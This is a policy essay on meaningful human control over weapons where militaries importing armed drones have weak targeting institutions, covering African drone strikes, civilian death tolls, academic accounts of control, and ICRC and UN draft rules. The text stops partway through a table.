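# Meaningful human control where targeting institutions are weak

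## How armed drones reached African militaries and how a strike is decided

Meaningful human control means that people have enough knowledge, time and authority over an attack to judge it and answer for it. Governments and campaigners demand it mainly for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, has proposed rules to keep such weapons under human control, and states have been negotiating their own rules in UN talks. Such rules require the people who use the weapon to recognise a lawful target, foresee who else the explosion will hurt, and call off the attack if the scene changes. To do this, a military needs a targeting institution, meaning the people, procedures and records it uses to find, check, approve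 and review targets.

Some armies have much more developed targeting institutions than others. The question of meaningful human control is sharpest for importing militaries, which buy their armed drones abroad and developed neither the weapons nor the procedures for using them. Many of these militaries are African. Armed drones have spread quickly in Africa since about 2020, and researchers have recorded many of the civilian deaths from the strikes that followed. As far as anyone can tell, a human crew chose the target in nearly all of those strikes. The African record is therefore evidence about how people use weapons they control, and it bears on autonomous weapons only by inference.

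### Drones, loitering munitions and autonomous weapons

allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* defines a drone as "essentially a remotely piloted aircraft" that can watch, follow and sometimes strike. When a remotely piloted drone is armed, a crew on the ground flies it over a data link, watches its video, chooses each target and releases each weapon. Most of the African cases involve medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which can circle for many hours with small guided missiles or bombs under their wings. The best known is the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (Allen, 2025), a study from the US Defense Department's Africa Center for Strategic Studies, calls it the most popular combat drone in Africa. A MALE drone may take off, hold its course and land by itself, but it is still remotely piloted as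 long as a person chooses what it hits.

A loitering munition is closer to a missile. The aircraft and warhead are a single unit that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it and is destroyed. In many models, an operator watching a camera chooses the target. A few, such as Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, can choose targets on their own, which makes them autonomous weapon systems in the sense given above. News reports often call loitering munitions "suicide" or "kamikaze" drones, but they also use these terms for cheap aircraft that fly to coordinates entered before launch. Several of these types have been used in Sudan's war. Allen lists a Sudanese-made loitering munition, the Kamin-25, on the army's side, and Chinese-made Sunflower attack drones on the side of its enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF).

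An autonomous weapon differs from a remotely piloted one in that it selects the target itself. An observer cannot tell the two apart by the shape of the aircraft, and a software update could make an existing remotely piloted model autonomous.

### Who sold armed drones to whom

Until about 2015, few countries other than the United States, Britain and Israel had medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* recounts that the US and Israel, which built the first armed ones, exported surveillance models freely but rarely exported armed models. China and Turkey then began selling armed drones at lower prices to governments that had few other ways to get them. Inkstick names Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Libya and Burkina Faso among the African buyers.

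Foreign forces carried out the earlier strikes. The first confirmed one on the continent came in June 2011, when a US drone attacked a convoy carrying leaders of the armed group Al-Shabaab in Somalia. In 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, which held Tripoli, used TB2s to help repel an offensive by the rival Libyan National Army. Allen credits that victory with spurring a wave of drone purchases by African governments. Soon after, Ethiopia's government used drones from Turkey, China, Iran and the United Arab Emirates in a counteroffensive against Tigrayan forces, who had advanced to within 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa.

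Mali's military government received its first TB2s in late 2022, according to *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026), an investigation by the open-source research group Bellingcat and the magazine *Jeune Afrique*. In Burkina Faso, state television was showing TB2 strikes by April 2023. Sudan's army flies TB2s alongside Iranian Mohajer and Ababil drones. The RSF has no air force, but it has acquired Chinese CH-4s, which are also MALE drones, and a mix of smaller types. According to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), the monitoring group ACLED traced the army's drone technology to Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the RSF's to networks linked to the Emirates. In Somalia, both the United States and Turkey have carried out drone strikes in support of the government.

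Allen counted 32 Turkish supply agreements with African buyers up to 2025, 28 of them since 2021, against 27 for China. Nigeria had made the most purchases, 18, followed by Algeria with 15, Ethiopia with 12 and Morocco with 11. The often-repeated total of at least 31 African countries with military drones comes from the same study. It covers everything from hand-launched surveillance craft weighing less than a pound to aircraft that carry 2,000-pound bombs, so it is not a count of states that can carry out a strike. *Turkish Drones Are Quietly Redrawing Africa's Security Map* (Diarra, 2026), a news article, puts the number of African states flying Turkish drones at about 11 by June 2026.

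A typical TB2 package contains six aircraft, ground control stations, video terminals and support equipment, and crews need months of training to use it well. Small Wars Journal (2026) nevertheless lists a "reduced need for operational expertise" among the reasons drones have spread. Preparing crews to fly the TB2 is still easier than raising a squadron of fighter pilots, and a government can have the aircraft over a battlefield within a year of signing. The package does not include image analysts, legal advisers or a method for estimating civilian harm, so the buyer has to find those elsewhere.

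### The rules on attack, and one strike from start to finish

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs the decision to strike. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I, codifies most IHL rules on attacks. Some arms exporters, including Turkey, have never joined the treaty, but its three central rules also bind states as customary law, in both civil wars and wars between states.

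The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to target only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and decide attacks to do what is feasible to spare civilians. This includes verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, warning people where circumstances permit, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

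A well-staffed force divides the work of applying these rules into a series of jobs. Titles differ between militaries, and those used here are common in the larger NATO air forces. Suppose a drone is circling over a village and a pick-up truck stops at the edge of the market.

An intelligence officer probably sent the drone because of an informant's tip, an intercepted call or a vehicle seen leaving a known camp. Two people fly the mission from a ground station, and their job at this stage is to find something and track it. The pilot keeps the aircraft in position, and the sensor operator steers the camera to keep the truck in view.

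Image analysts, often in another building, watch the same video as the drone crew to work out what the crew has found. They compare it with earlier footage of the place, look for weapons, uniforms or loads under a tarpaulin, and report what they can see and how sure they are. The intelligence officer checks their assessment against other sources, since video alone rarely establishes who a person is. Someone carrying a rifle may be an insurgent, a village guard or a herder. A targeting officer also checks the location against the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites.

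If the truck still looks like a lawful target, a collateral damage analyst works out who else the strike might kill. For a given munition and fuse, the analyst draws the radius within which blast and fragments are dangerous and estimates how many people are inside it at that hour. The estimate for the same place can differ greatly between market day and the day after. If the number is high, the analyst or a weapons specialist looks for a way to lower it, perhaps by using a smaller warhead or waiting until the truck is back on an open road.

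A legal adviser then reads the file and assesses whether the evidence shows that the truck is a military objective, whether the expected harm would be excessive, and whether the staff has overlooked a precaution it could still take. The adviser gives an opinion, but a commander with authority to approve strikes makes the decision. Forces usually fix in advance how much expected civilian harm an officer of a given rank may accept. Requests above that level go to someone more senior, which deliberately slows approval.

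Once the strike is approved, the crew checks the scene one last time and releases the weapon. On most drones of this class, the weapon is a laser-guided missile or small bomb. The pilot fires it, and the sensor operator keeps a laser spot on the truck until impact. The flight can last about half a minute. If a child walks into view early in the flight, the sensor operator can still divert the missile to empty ground by moving the laser spot.

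The aircraft then stays overhead while analysts check whether the strike destroyed the truck and look for casualties they did not expect. Cameras cannot see under a collapsed roof or follow the wounded to a clinic, so a serious review also draws on residents, hospitals and aid workers. If there are credible reports of civilian deaths, an investigating officer who had no part in the strike establishes what happened. The findings go back to the staff, who correct the no-strike list, the estimates or the training.

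The whole sequence may take weeks for a building that analysts have studied beforehand. It may take minutes for a moving vehicle, with staff talking over one another on a shared channel and several steps happening at once. A small force may give three or four of these jobs to the same officer or leave some unfilled. The crew can still fire, because releasing a weapon requires only the two people in the ground station.

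### How many civilians have died

The most careful count of civilian deaths for the importing militaries is *Death on Delivery*, by the British drone-monitoring group Drone Wars UK. It found that MALE drone strikes killed at least 943 civilians in at least 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024, in the conflicts of Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan. Five of these six states fly the TB2, and several also have Chinese Wing Loong II or Iranian Mohajer-6 drones. Ethiopia accounts for more than half of the deaths, with over 490 civilians killed in 26 strikes, according to The North Africa Post's *Surge in drone strikes across Africa leads to nearly 1,000 civilian deaths*. Two very large strikes, one in Ethiopia and one in Nigeria, account for nearly a fifth of the total.

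The data came from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a US-based organisation that logs violent incidents worldwide. ACLED puts aircraft and drone strikes in one category, so the researchers had to separate them. According to the notes to its incident table, Drone Wars UK included entries up to 20 November 2024 that explicitly described a drone strike and recorded civilian casualties. It kept an "air strike" only where another report confirmed that a drone was involved, and it left out cases where the accounts were unclear or contradictory. The table cites a source besides ACLED for nearly every incident, though the quality varies. For one Ethiopian case, the source is a Human Rights Watch investigation that matched fragments to a Turkish missile, but for some others it is little more than a post on X.

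These choices lower the count, and so does geography. Vandermeersch located more than a dozen strikes in Mali but describes them as a fraction of those in the north, where many sites are too remote for anyone to check. The table lists four incidents in Sudan, all in Khartoum, while ACLED logged 264 drone strikes across Sudan in 2024 alone. Many of those will have hit fighters. For many others, probably nobody could establish who died or what kind of aircraft fired. The figure of 943 is therefore cautious, though not quite the lowest the data allow, since the smallest tolls given for each incident add up to a little over 900.

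Broader statistics show the trend but don't isolate civilian deaths from drones. ADF Magazine cites Bloomberg figures showing that civilian deaths from drones and piloted aircraft together rose from 149 in 2020 to 1,418 in 2023. Allen reports that 484 drone strikes in 13 African countries killed 1,176 people in 2024, including fighters. ACLED data in Arab News' *African armies turn to drones with devastating civilian impact*, apparently for the same year, show 82 strikes in Burkina Faso, 62 in Mali and 54 in Ethiopia.

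The newest figures, for Sudan, are far higher. ACLED recorded at least 2,670 combatants and civilians killed by drones there in 2025, seven times the 2024 figure. Sky News' *Sudan shows how the nature of war is changing* (2026) reported that ACLED logged at least 198 strikes in the first two months of 2026. At least 52 of them caused civilian casualties, and those 52 killed 478 people. In a November press release republished as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the UN Human Rights Office confirmed that drones had killed more than 1,630 civilians between January and October 2026.

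| Period | Where | Deaths | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to November 2024 | Six countries | At least 943 | Civilians; MALE drones only | Drone Wars UK |
| 2024 | 13 countries | 1,176 | Civilians and fighters; all drones | Allen |
| 2025 | Sudan | At least 2,670 | Civilians and fighters; all drones | The Independent |
| January to October 2026 | Sudan | Over 1,630 | Civilians; all drones, both warring parties | allAfrica |

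On these numbers, drones killed more civilians in one country in ten months than the Drone Wars UK researchers could confirm for six countries in three years. The comparison is rough. Magdy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Drone strikes kill over 1,000 civilians in Sudan*, that both sides now launch explosive-laden drones that crash into their targets. The UN total combines deaths from these drones with deaths from missiles fired by a TB2. It also does not divide the deaths between the army and the RSF. That split has probably shifted. Allen attributed over 90 per cent of recorded strikes in Sudan to the army in early 2025, whereas the UN attributed to the RSF all 29 drone strikes it counted on power and fuel sites between 20 October and 4 November 2026.

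The UN human rights office (OHCHR) expects the true toll to be higher than the one it could confirm. Part of the reason is that people kept silent about abuses because they justifiably feared retaliation, according to *Human rights situation in Sudan*, OHCHR's report on the first half of 2025.

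## What makes human control meaningful, and who holds it

### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of an argument over British policy. In 2011 a doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area and reports its finds to a person, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor readings would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Ministers were meanwhile assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, responded that this assurance needed a definition of human control. Someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so under a loose enough definition every weapon is under human control.

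Article 36 proposed three requirements: adequate information, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. The first, which is the most demanding, covers the target's surroundings, the reason for proposing this object as a target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Article 36 wanted "others responsible for attack planning" to have this information too, so even the earliest version of the idea applied to people beyond the operator. It also tied control to individual attacks, but other speakers soon dropped that qualifier. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that this made it unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its targeting functions or each attack.

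Proposals differ on how much information is adequate. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They derived three components of meaningful human control from how forces use weapons today: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon is properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. Their example of failure is a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes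 on, without knowing what they are firing at or why.

Horowitz and Scharre do not require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot may bomb a planned target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders have already approved, and in close air support a controller on the ground may hold the main responsibility for the bomb. Each person answers for their own part and may rely on colleagues, but not blindly. This seems right, but the argument depends on the institutions in its examples. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that would not condemn weapons in uncontroversial use, so they started from practices in which the lawyers and staff officers already exist, and a pilot without those people has nobody to rely on.

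Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wrote for delegates to the UN talks and began from two premises they expected most of them to share. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. From these they drew four elements:

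- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, with the potential to intervene;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They also spread control over three periods: before the fighting, when people design, buy and train on a weapon; during attacks; and afterwards, when someone has to answer for the results. When a state imports its drones, control in the first period is split between the manufacturer, which designs them, and the state, which has to learn their limits.

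Roff and Moyes argue that a human must exercise legal judgement over each attack at the tactical level, because the duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack. In their view, a general's standing orders cannot replace that judgement. Yet they also accept that the information behind it comes from a wider system of people and machines. It is not obvious that tactical users can exercise this judgement when they have never seen the evidence.

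### Tracking and tracing

These lists set out what control requires but don't quite explain why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for the explanation in the philosophy of moral responsibility. They used a theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza in which people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extended "the process" beyond one person's head to include machines, screens and other people.

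Their first condition is tracking. The whole decision-making system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. They define this through what would happen if things were different, an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and let M be the method an attacker uses to find out. M tracks P if two things hold:

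- if P were true, M would report that children are present;
- if P were false, M would not report it.

A correct result on a given occasion is therefore not enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

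The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helped to design, deploy or operate the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who was unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but had chosen to drink. Suppose, however, that programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. The system is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone meant well, because no one person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its effects.

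Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an unlawful attack as controlled if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry it out, because the weapon did what the commander wanted and the commander is plainly to blame. This matters for the African record because control in their sense is necessary for a decent use of force but does not guarantee one. A crew that deliberately hits a market is exercising control, so a civilian death does not by itself show that control was missing.

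Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about autonomous systems, but their conditions apply to any system made up of people and equipment, such as a crew flying a TB2. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations if the state using them followed steps like those in NATO's targeting doctrine and humans still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an attack from a distance through rules and planning, but they doubt that having a procedure is enough, because an official duty to weigh the relevant factors does not make a commander able to do it. Those factors include the weapon's accuracy, the civilians nearby, the chance of enemy tampering and the staff's ability to switch the weapon off in time. A military that imports its weapons may not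 have targeting steps like NATO's at all, in which case Roorda's conclusion does not apply to it.

### An F-16 on a cloudy night

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, studied what those steps involve in practice, drawing on targeting courses, military exercises, and interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argued that any analysis of human control should center on military targeting practice. She worked through a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post adapted from a longer article then in progress.

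A piloted F-16 carries GPS-guided bombs to attack a military compound at night, under cloud and in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the expected civilian harm, a recommended choice of weapons, the exact aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander at a higher headquarters have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. The bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound in that weather, and never gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

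On a strict reading of Roff and Moyes, the pilot's role looks uncomfortably like pressing a button on a computer's cue. But the pilot arguably makes an informed decision, since the briefing described a known target and a predictable effect. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the pilot, because much of the control lies in decisions made before the pilot reached the aircraft, when people set the objectives, approved the target, estimated the harm and chose the bomb. She calls this distributed control, and asks instead how the military organisation as a whole does or does not ensure control over its critical targeting decisions. Her 2019 article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

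The obvious danger of distributing control among many people is that none of them holds enough of it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina, argues against distributed control of autonomous weapons for roughly this reason. The law calls for judgements about a specific attack in specific circumstances, so control has to rest mainly with the user at the point of use, and human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for it.

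The two positions may be closer than they sound. Roff and Moyes say a person must start the attack while the information behind it is still relevant. Information goes out of date at different speeds. A walled barracks that analysts identified on Monday is still a barracks on Thursday night, but an assessment that a road is empty may be worthless ten minutes later. A strike can rely on the staff's work for as long as it stays true, and after that somebody has to look again and be able to stop the strike. Both positions require somebody to have produced the assessment in the first place.

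Ekelhof's evidence comes from well-staffed forces that work to NATO doctrine, so it describes how control is distributed where there are enough people to share it. More recent writing has moved in her direction. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) discusses the US Defense Department and argues that the human's location matters less than how much control humans retain over the process or system. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes a hypothetical strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. It considers the roles of the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon for that area, whereas public debate would consider only the operator's.

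Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command* and want to replace "control" with "command". They think "control" implies micromanaging machines that will soon need little of it. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Australian doctrine, which they use, describes that trust as "the result of shared confidence across an organisation" and makes it depend on competence at the task. They want to let armed forces delegate more, but commanders who supervise less directly must rely more on shared understanding and training.

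Outside the military, researchers on AI oversight have described reviewers who are present but useless. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement, and treats it as an organisational problem. It recommends testing reviewers for expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from pressure. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that a person who must click "approve" on every decision may provide no oversight, while someone who monitors the process from outside and has real power to intervene may provide a good deal. *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) raises the same worry about software that suggests targets to a human. The human's signature makes the attack look lawful, but the software may leave the signer without the information needed to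 judge whether it is.

### The argument, and one drone in two armies

Put together, these accounts support an argument about militaries with weak targeting institutions.

1. A person has meaningful control over an attack only if that person, or someone whose work the person has good reason to rely on, knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack.
2. In most strikes an organisation produces the greater part of that knowledge, before the crew arrives and away from the cockpit or ground station.
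3. Where no organisation does this work, the person who approves the strike often lacks the knowledge and has no good reason to rely on what others say.
4. So in such a military a human can choose the target, approve the strike and release the weapon, and the approval can still be empty.

Everyone cited above accepts the first premise, though they disagree about how much is enough. The second rests largely on Ekelhof's account, and it has exceptions. For example, a crew looking at a column of tanks in open desert can see most of what it needs to know, so a small force may control that strike well. The third is an inference that nobody in this literature has tested with data, and it has to be checked against actual strikes. For these reasons, the conclusion is worded with "can". It also doesn't imply that approvals in a well-staffed military are sound, since large staffs have approved terrible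 strikes too.

A hypothetical operator, with the same training, flies the same model of drone for two different armies. In each case, an informant reports that insurgents are meeting in a walled compound outside a small town, and the camera shows eleven men in the yard, several with rifles, and two trucks by the gate.

The first army has footage of the compound from the past three weeks. An analyst sees that men gather there every Friday, stay an hour and walk home to the town. An intelligence officer calls the district and learns that the village guard collects its pay there. Someone also finds that the informant's last two reports were wrong. The operator hears all this and turns the aircraft round. In the second army, an officer telephones the ground station with the coordinates and says the men are confirmed terrorists. The operator sees rifles on the screen and fires.

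The operator in the second army is somewhat better placed than the person with the light bulb. He can see the yard, would probably hold fire if children ran into it, and can steer the missile away. He controls where and when the weapon lands, but not whether these are the right men, because nothing he can see would look different if they were not. Tracking therefore fails. Tracing may also fail if the officer on the telephone supposes that the crew will confirm the target on camera, while the crew supposes that the officer has already confirmed it.

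Suppose next that the informant was right, and both armies strike. The second army has killed insurgents, and its spokesman can truthfully say so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case. A viewer watches Roger Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has interrupted play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the viewer's belief is true, but only by luck, and it doesn't count as knowledge. The second army's success is also a matter of luck, so one good strike is weak evidence that a force controls its weapons.

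### When the small force knows more

A serious objection is that the first army in the example presents large staffs too favourably. A battalion commander who grew up in the district may know the compound, the trucks and half of the men in the yard. An analyst a thousand kilometres away sees shapes, and may mistake a wedding for a gathering of fighters because both involve men with rifles. Suchman, in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks, points out that military rules always need interpreting for the situation at hand, and people who belong to a place are often best at that. Roff and Moyes list proximity to the source among the things that give people confidence in information, and by that measure the small force may have a clear advantage.

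Much of this is correct, and it should change what one looks for, since the number of staff is a poor test of control. The second premise requires an organisation, but not a big one or one with NATO job titles. A commander, a scout who knows the valley and a radio operator who can reach them before launch are a small targeting institution, and for some targets a good one. A force that has this and no legal branch may control a given strike better than a headquarters full of analysts who have never been there.

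Local knowledge still has to reach the person who decides, and armed drones make that harder. A MALE drone can strike in one district in the morning and by the afternoon in another, where nobody in the unit has ever lived. The commander who knows the compound may not be the officer who approves the strike. People with local knowledge also have relatives, debts and land disputes, and could falsely identify a rival as an insurgent. That is a reason to consider past reliability and verifiability alongside proximity, as Roff and Moyes do. A unit can know whether an informant has been reliable only if someone went back after earlier strikes, found out who died and kept a record. Nor does knowing a town tell someone how far fragments from a particular warhead will travel through a mud wall.

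## What the ICRC and the UN texts ask of a weapon's user

Two sets of proposed rules break the demand for human control into separate clauses. The ICRC published its proposals in May 2021, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) sets out the legal reasoning behind them. Governments have been drafting the other set in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all 128 member states worked on a draft called the rolling text, which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Neither set is binding as it stands, though many clauses repeat duties that states already have under international humanitarian law. Most clauses also depend on somebody knowing something about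 the weapon or the target, and in a small force it is often unclear who that would be.

### The ICRC's two bans and four limits

The ICRC's first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those designed so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. To comply with this ban, someone with technical knowledge has to find out whether the target profile (the sensor pattern that triggers a strike) picks out military objects, how often the sensor misreads it, and whether the software still works when an enemy tries to deceive it. A state that designs its own weapons has test engineers for this. An importing military would mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's figures, which may come from places very different from the Sahel.

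The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's reason is that a person's legal status depends on conduct, intent and context, which sensors cannot reliably interpret. A civilian who carries rifles out of an army base during a war is still protected from attack if he is stealing them to sell. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers may attack him while he does it. A sensor would pick up the same movements in both cases. Surrender is no easier to interpret, because states disagree on what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Cameroon and France among those that take it as surrender, and Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that take it as an offer to talk.

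This ban would spare an importing military the hardest intelligence work, because a force complies with it simply by never sending an autonomous weapon against people. For the weapons that remain, the ICRC's 2021 proposals contain four kinds of limit:

- on the type of target, for instance only military objectives by nature;
- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates;
- on the situation, for instance only where there are no civilians;
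- on the human role, so that people supervise the weapon and can step in or switch it off in time.

The limit on targets does the most to reduce what a user has to know. A military objective by nature is an object that is military in itself, such as a tank, radar or warship. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, and they can become civilian again. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops and then returns to ordinary service. Before activating an autonomous weapon, the user has to judge every strike it might make, which is far easier if the weapon reacts only to objects that will still be military an hour later.

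Armed forces already work mostly within such limits. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where there are no civilians or where civilians are kept out, and an operator can nearly always intervene. Mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, are the main exception, and separate treaties now restrict them because of their record.

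The two bans and the limit on targets would leave an autonomous weapon little to attack in the Sahel, where insurgents mostly travel on motorbikes and in pick-ups. A pick-up with a mounted heavy machine gun is arguably military by nature, but the same model without one counts as an ordinary vehicle until somebody shows otherwise. An army could still use an autonomous weapon against enemy drones or artillery, but a person would have to keep choosing the target for most of what its drone crews now strike.

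### Which weapons the definitions cover

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one whose own sensors, once the weapon is activated, trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general target profile. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other respects, such as navigation or "locking on" to a target defined beforehand. It also excludes decision aids (software that helps people choose targets), which the ICRC covers in a separate submission on military AI.

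So a TB2 whose crew has picked out a truck falls outside the definition, as does a loitering munition that follows a car an operator has selected on a screen. A program that scans drone video and marks eleven men as probable insurgents is also outside it, provided a person decides to strike. IHL governs all three, but the ICRC's special bans and limits do not. Nearly all the recorded African strikes would therefore fall outside these proposals, as would targeting software, which an importing military could add to drones it already has.

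The UN definition is similar. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets the definition if a human sets the parameters of the target in advance.

The group was still arguing over this paragraph, number 25 in the final report, on its last day. Before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of it. The United Nations has published a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so the exact words are uncertain, but the reasoning is clear enough. The test is what a system can do, whatever its maker designed it for. A remotely piloted drone with a mode for finding its own targets would therefore seem to qualify.

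The chair also explained a new phrase, "specific group of targets", as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon sent against that formation appears to fall outside the definition. A weapon set to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley falls inside it, because the weapon selects which vehicles to hit. On the chair's account, the difference depends on whether people determined the group, not on how well they did so. An army would be outside the rules whether it identified the formation from one telephone call or after watching it for three weeks.

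### The clauses of the December 2025 text

The GGE on LAWS arranged the rolling text in five boxes, and the last three contain the duties. Box III begins by banning states from using an autonomous weapon that is indiscriminate by nature or otherwise incapable of lawful use, or one whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. States also may not use autonomous weapons to attack civilians. They must not make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

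A general rule follows, that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. States should secure it through five measures, among others:

- **7A:** keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and ethical considerations get due regard;
- **7B:** make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
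- **7C:** make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission;
- **7D:** make sure that somebody can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- **7E:** confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the group's 2023 report, in which the group already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, and for adequate training of operators.

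Meeting measure 7A takes the most knowledge. To assess whether an attack is lawful, a person needs to know, for example, what a pick-up at the edge of a market is carrying, who is standing near it, and how far the fragments will fly. The clause provides for a human and a chain of command but does not specify where this information comes from. The rolling text never uses the words "intelligence", "analyst" or "legal adviser", and it includes no method for estimating civilian harm.

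Boxes IV and V are more explicit about institutions. States should review the legality of an autonomous weapon before deploying it and, for as long as they keep it, after any significant modification. They should test it, including in realistic simulations, and give operators and the chain of command guidance and training. They should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have broken the law.

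These rules explicitly list legal review, training, guidance and investigation as duties, so the charge that they tacitly assume a well-staffed military is only partly fair. However, they use "must" only for investigation and "should" for the other three. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the paragraph on interfaces, guidance and training. The campaign holds that real accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon.

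The training clauses make knowledge of the weapon an explicit duty. Box V asks states to teach personnel the "capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions" in the circumstances they expect. The text mostly presupposes knowledge of the target and its surroundings, so an operator could pass such a course with full marks and still not know that the men in the compound are village guards collecting their pay.

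The table sorts the December clauses by what they depend on. The last column is inferred from the jobs in a well-staffed force, because the rolling text assigns almost none of them.

| Depends on | Clause | What someone has to know | Who or what would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A human assesses the legal obligations (III, 7A) | Whether the target is military and whether civilian harm would be excessive | Commander, with intelligence officer, image analysts and legal adviser |
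| Staff | Users can anticipate the effects (III, 2 and 7B) | Who is near the target and what the warhead will do there | Collateral damage analyst, with current intelligence |
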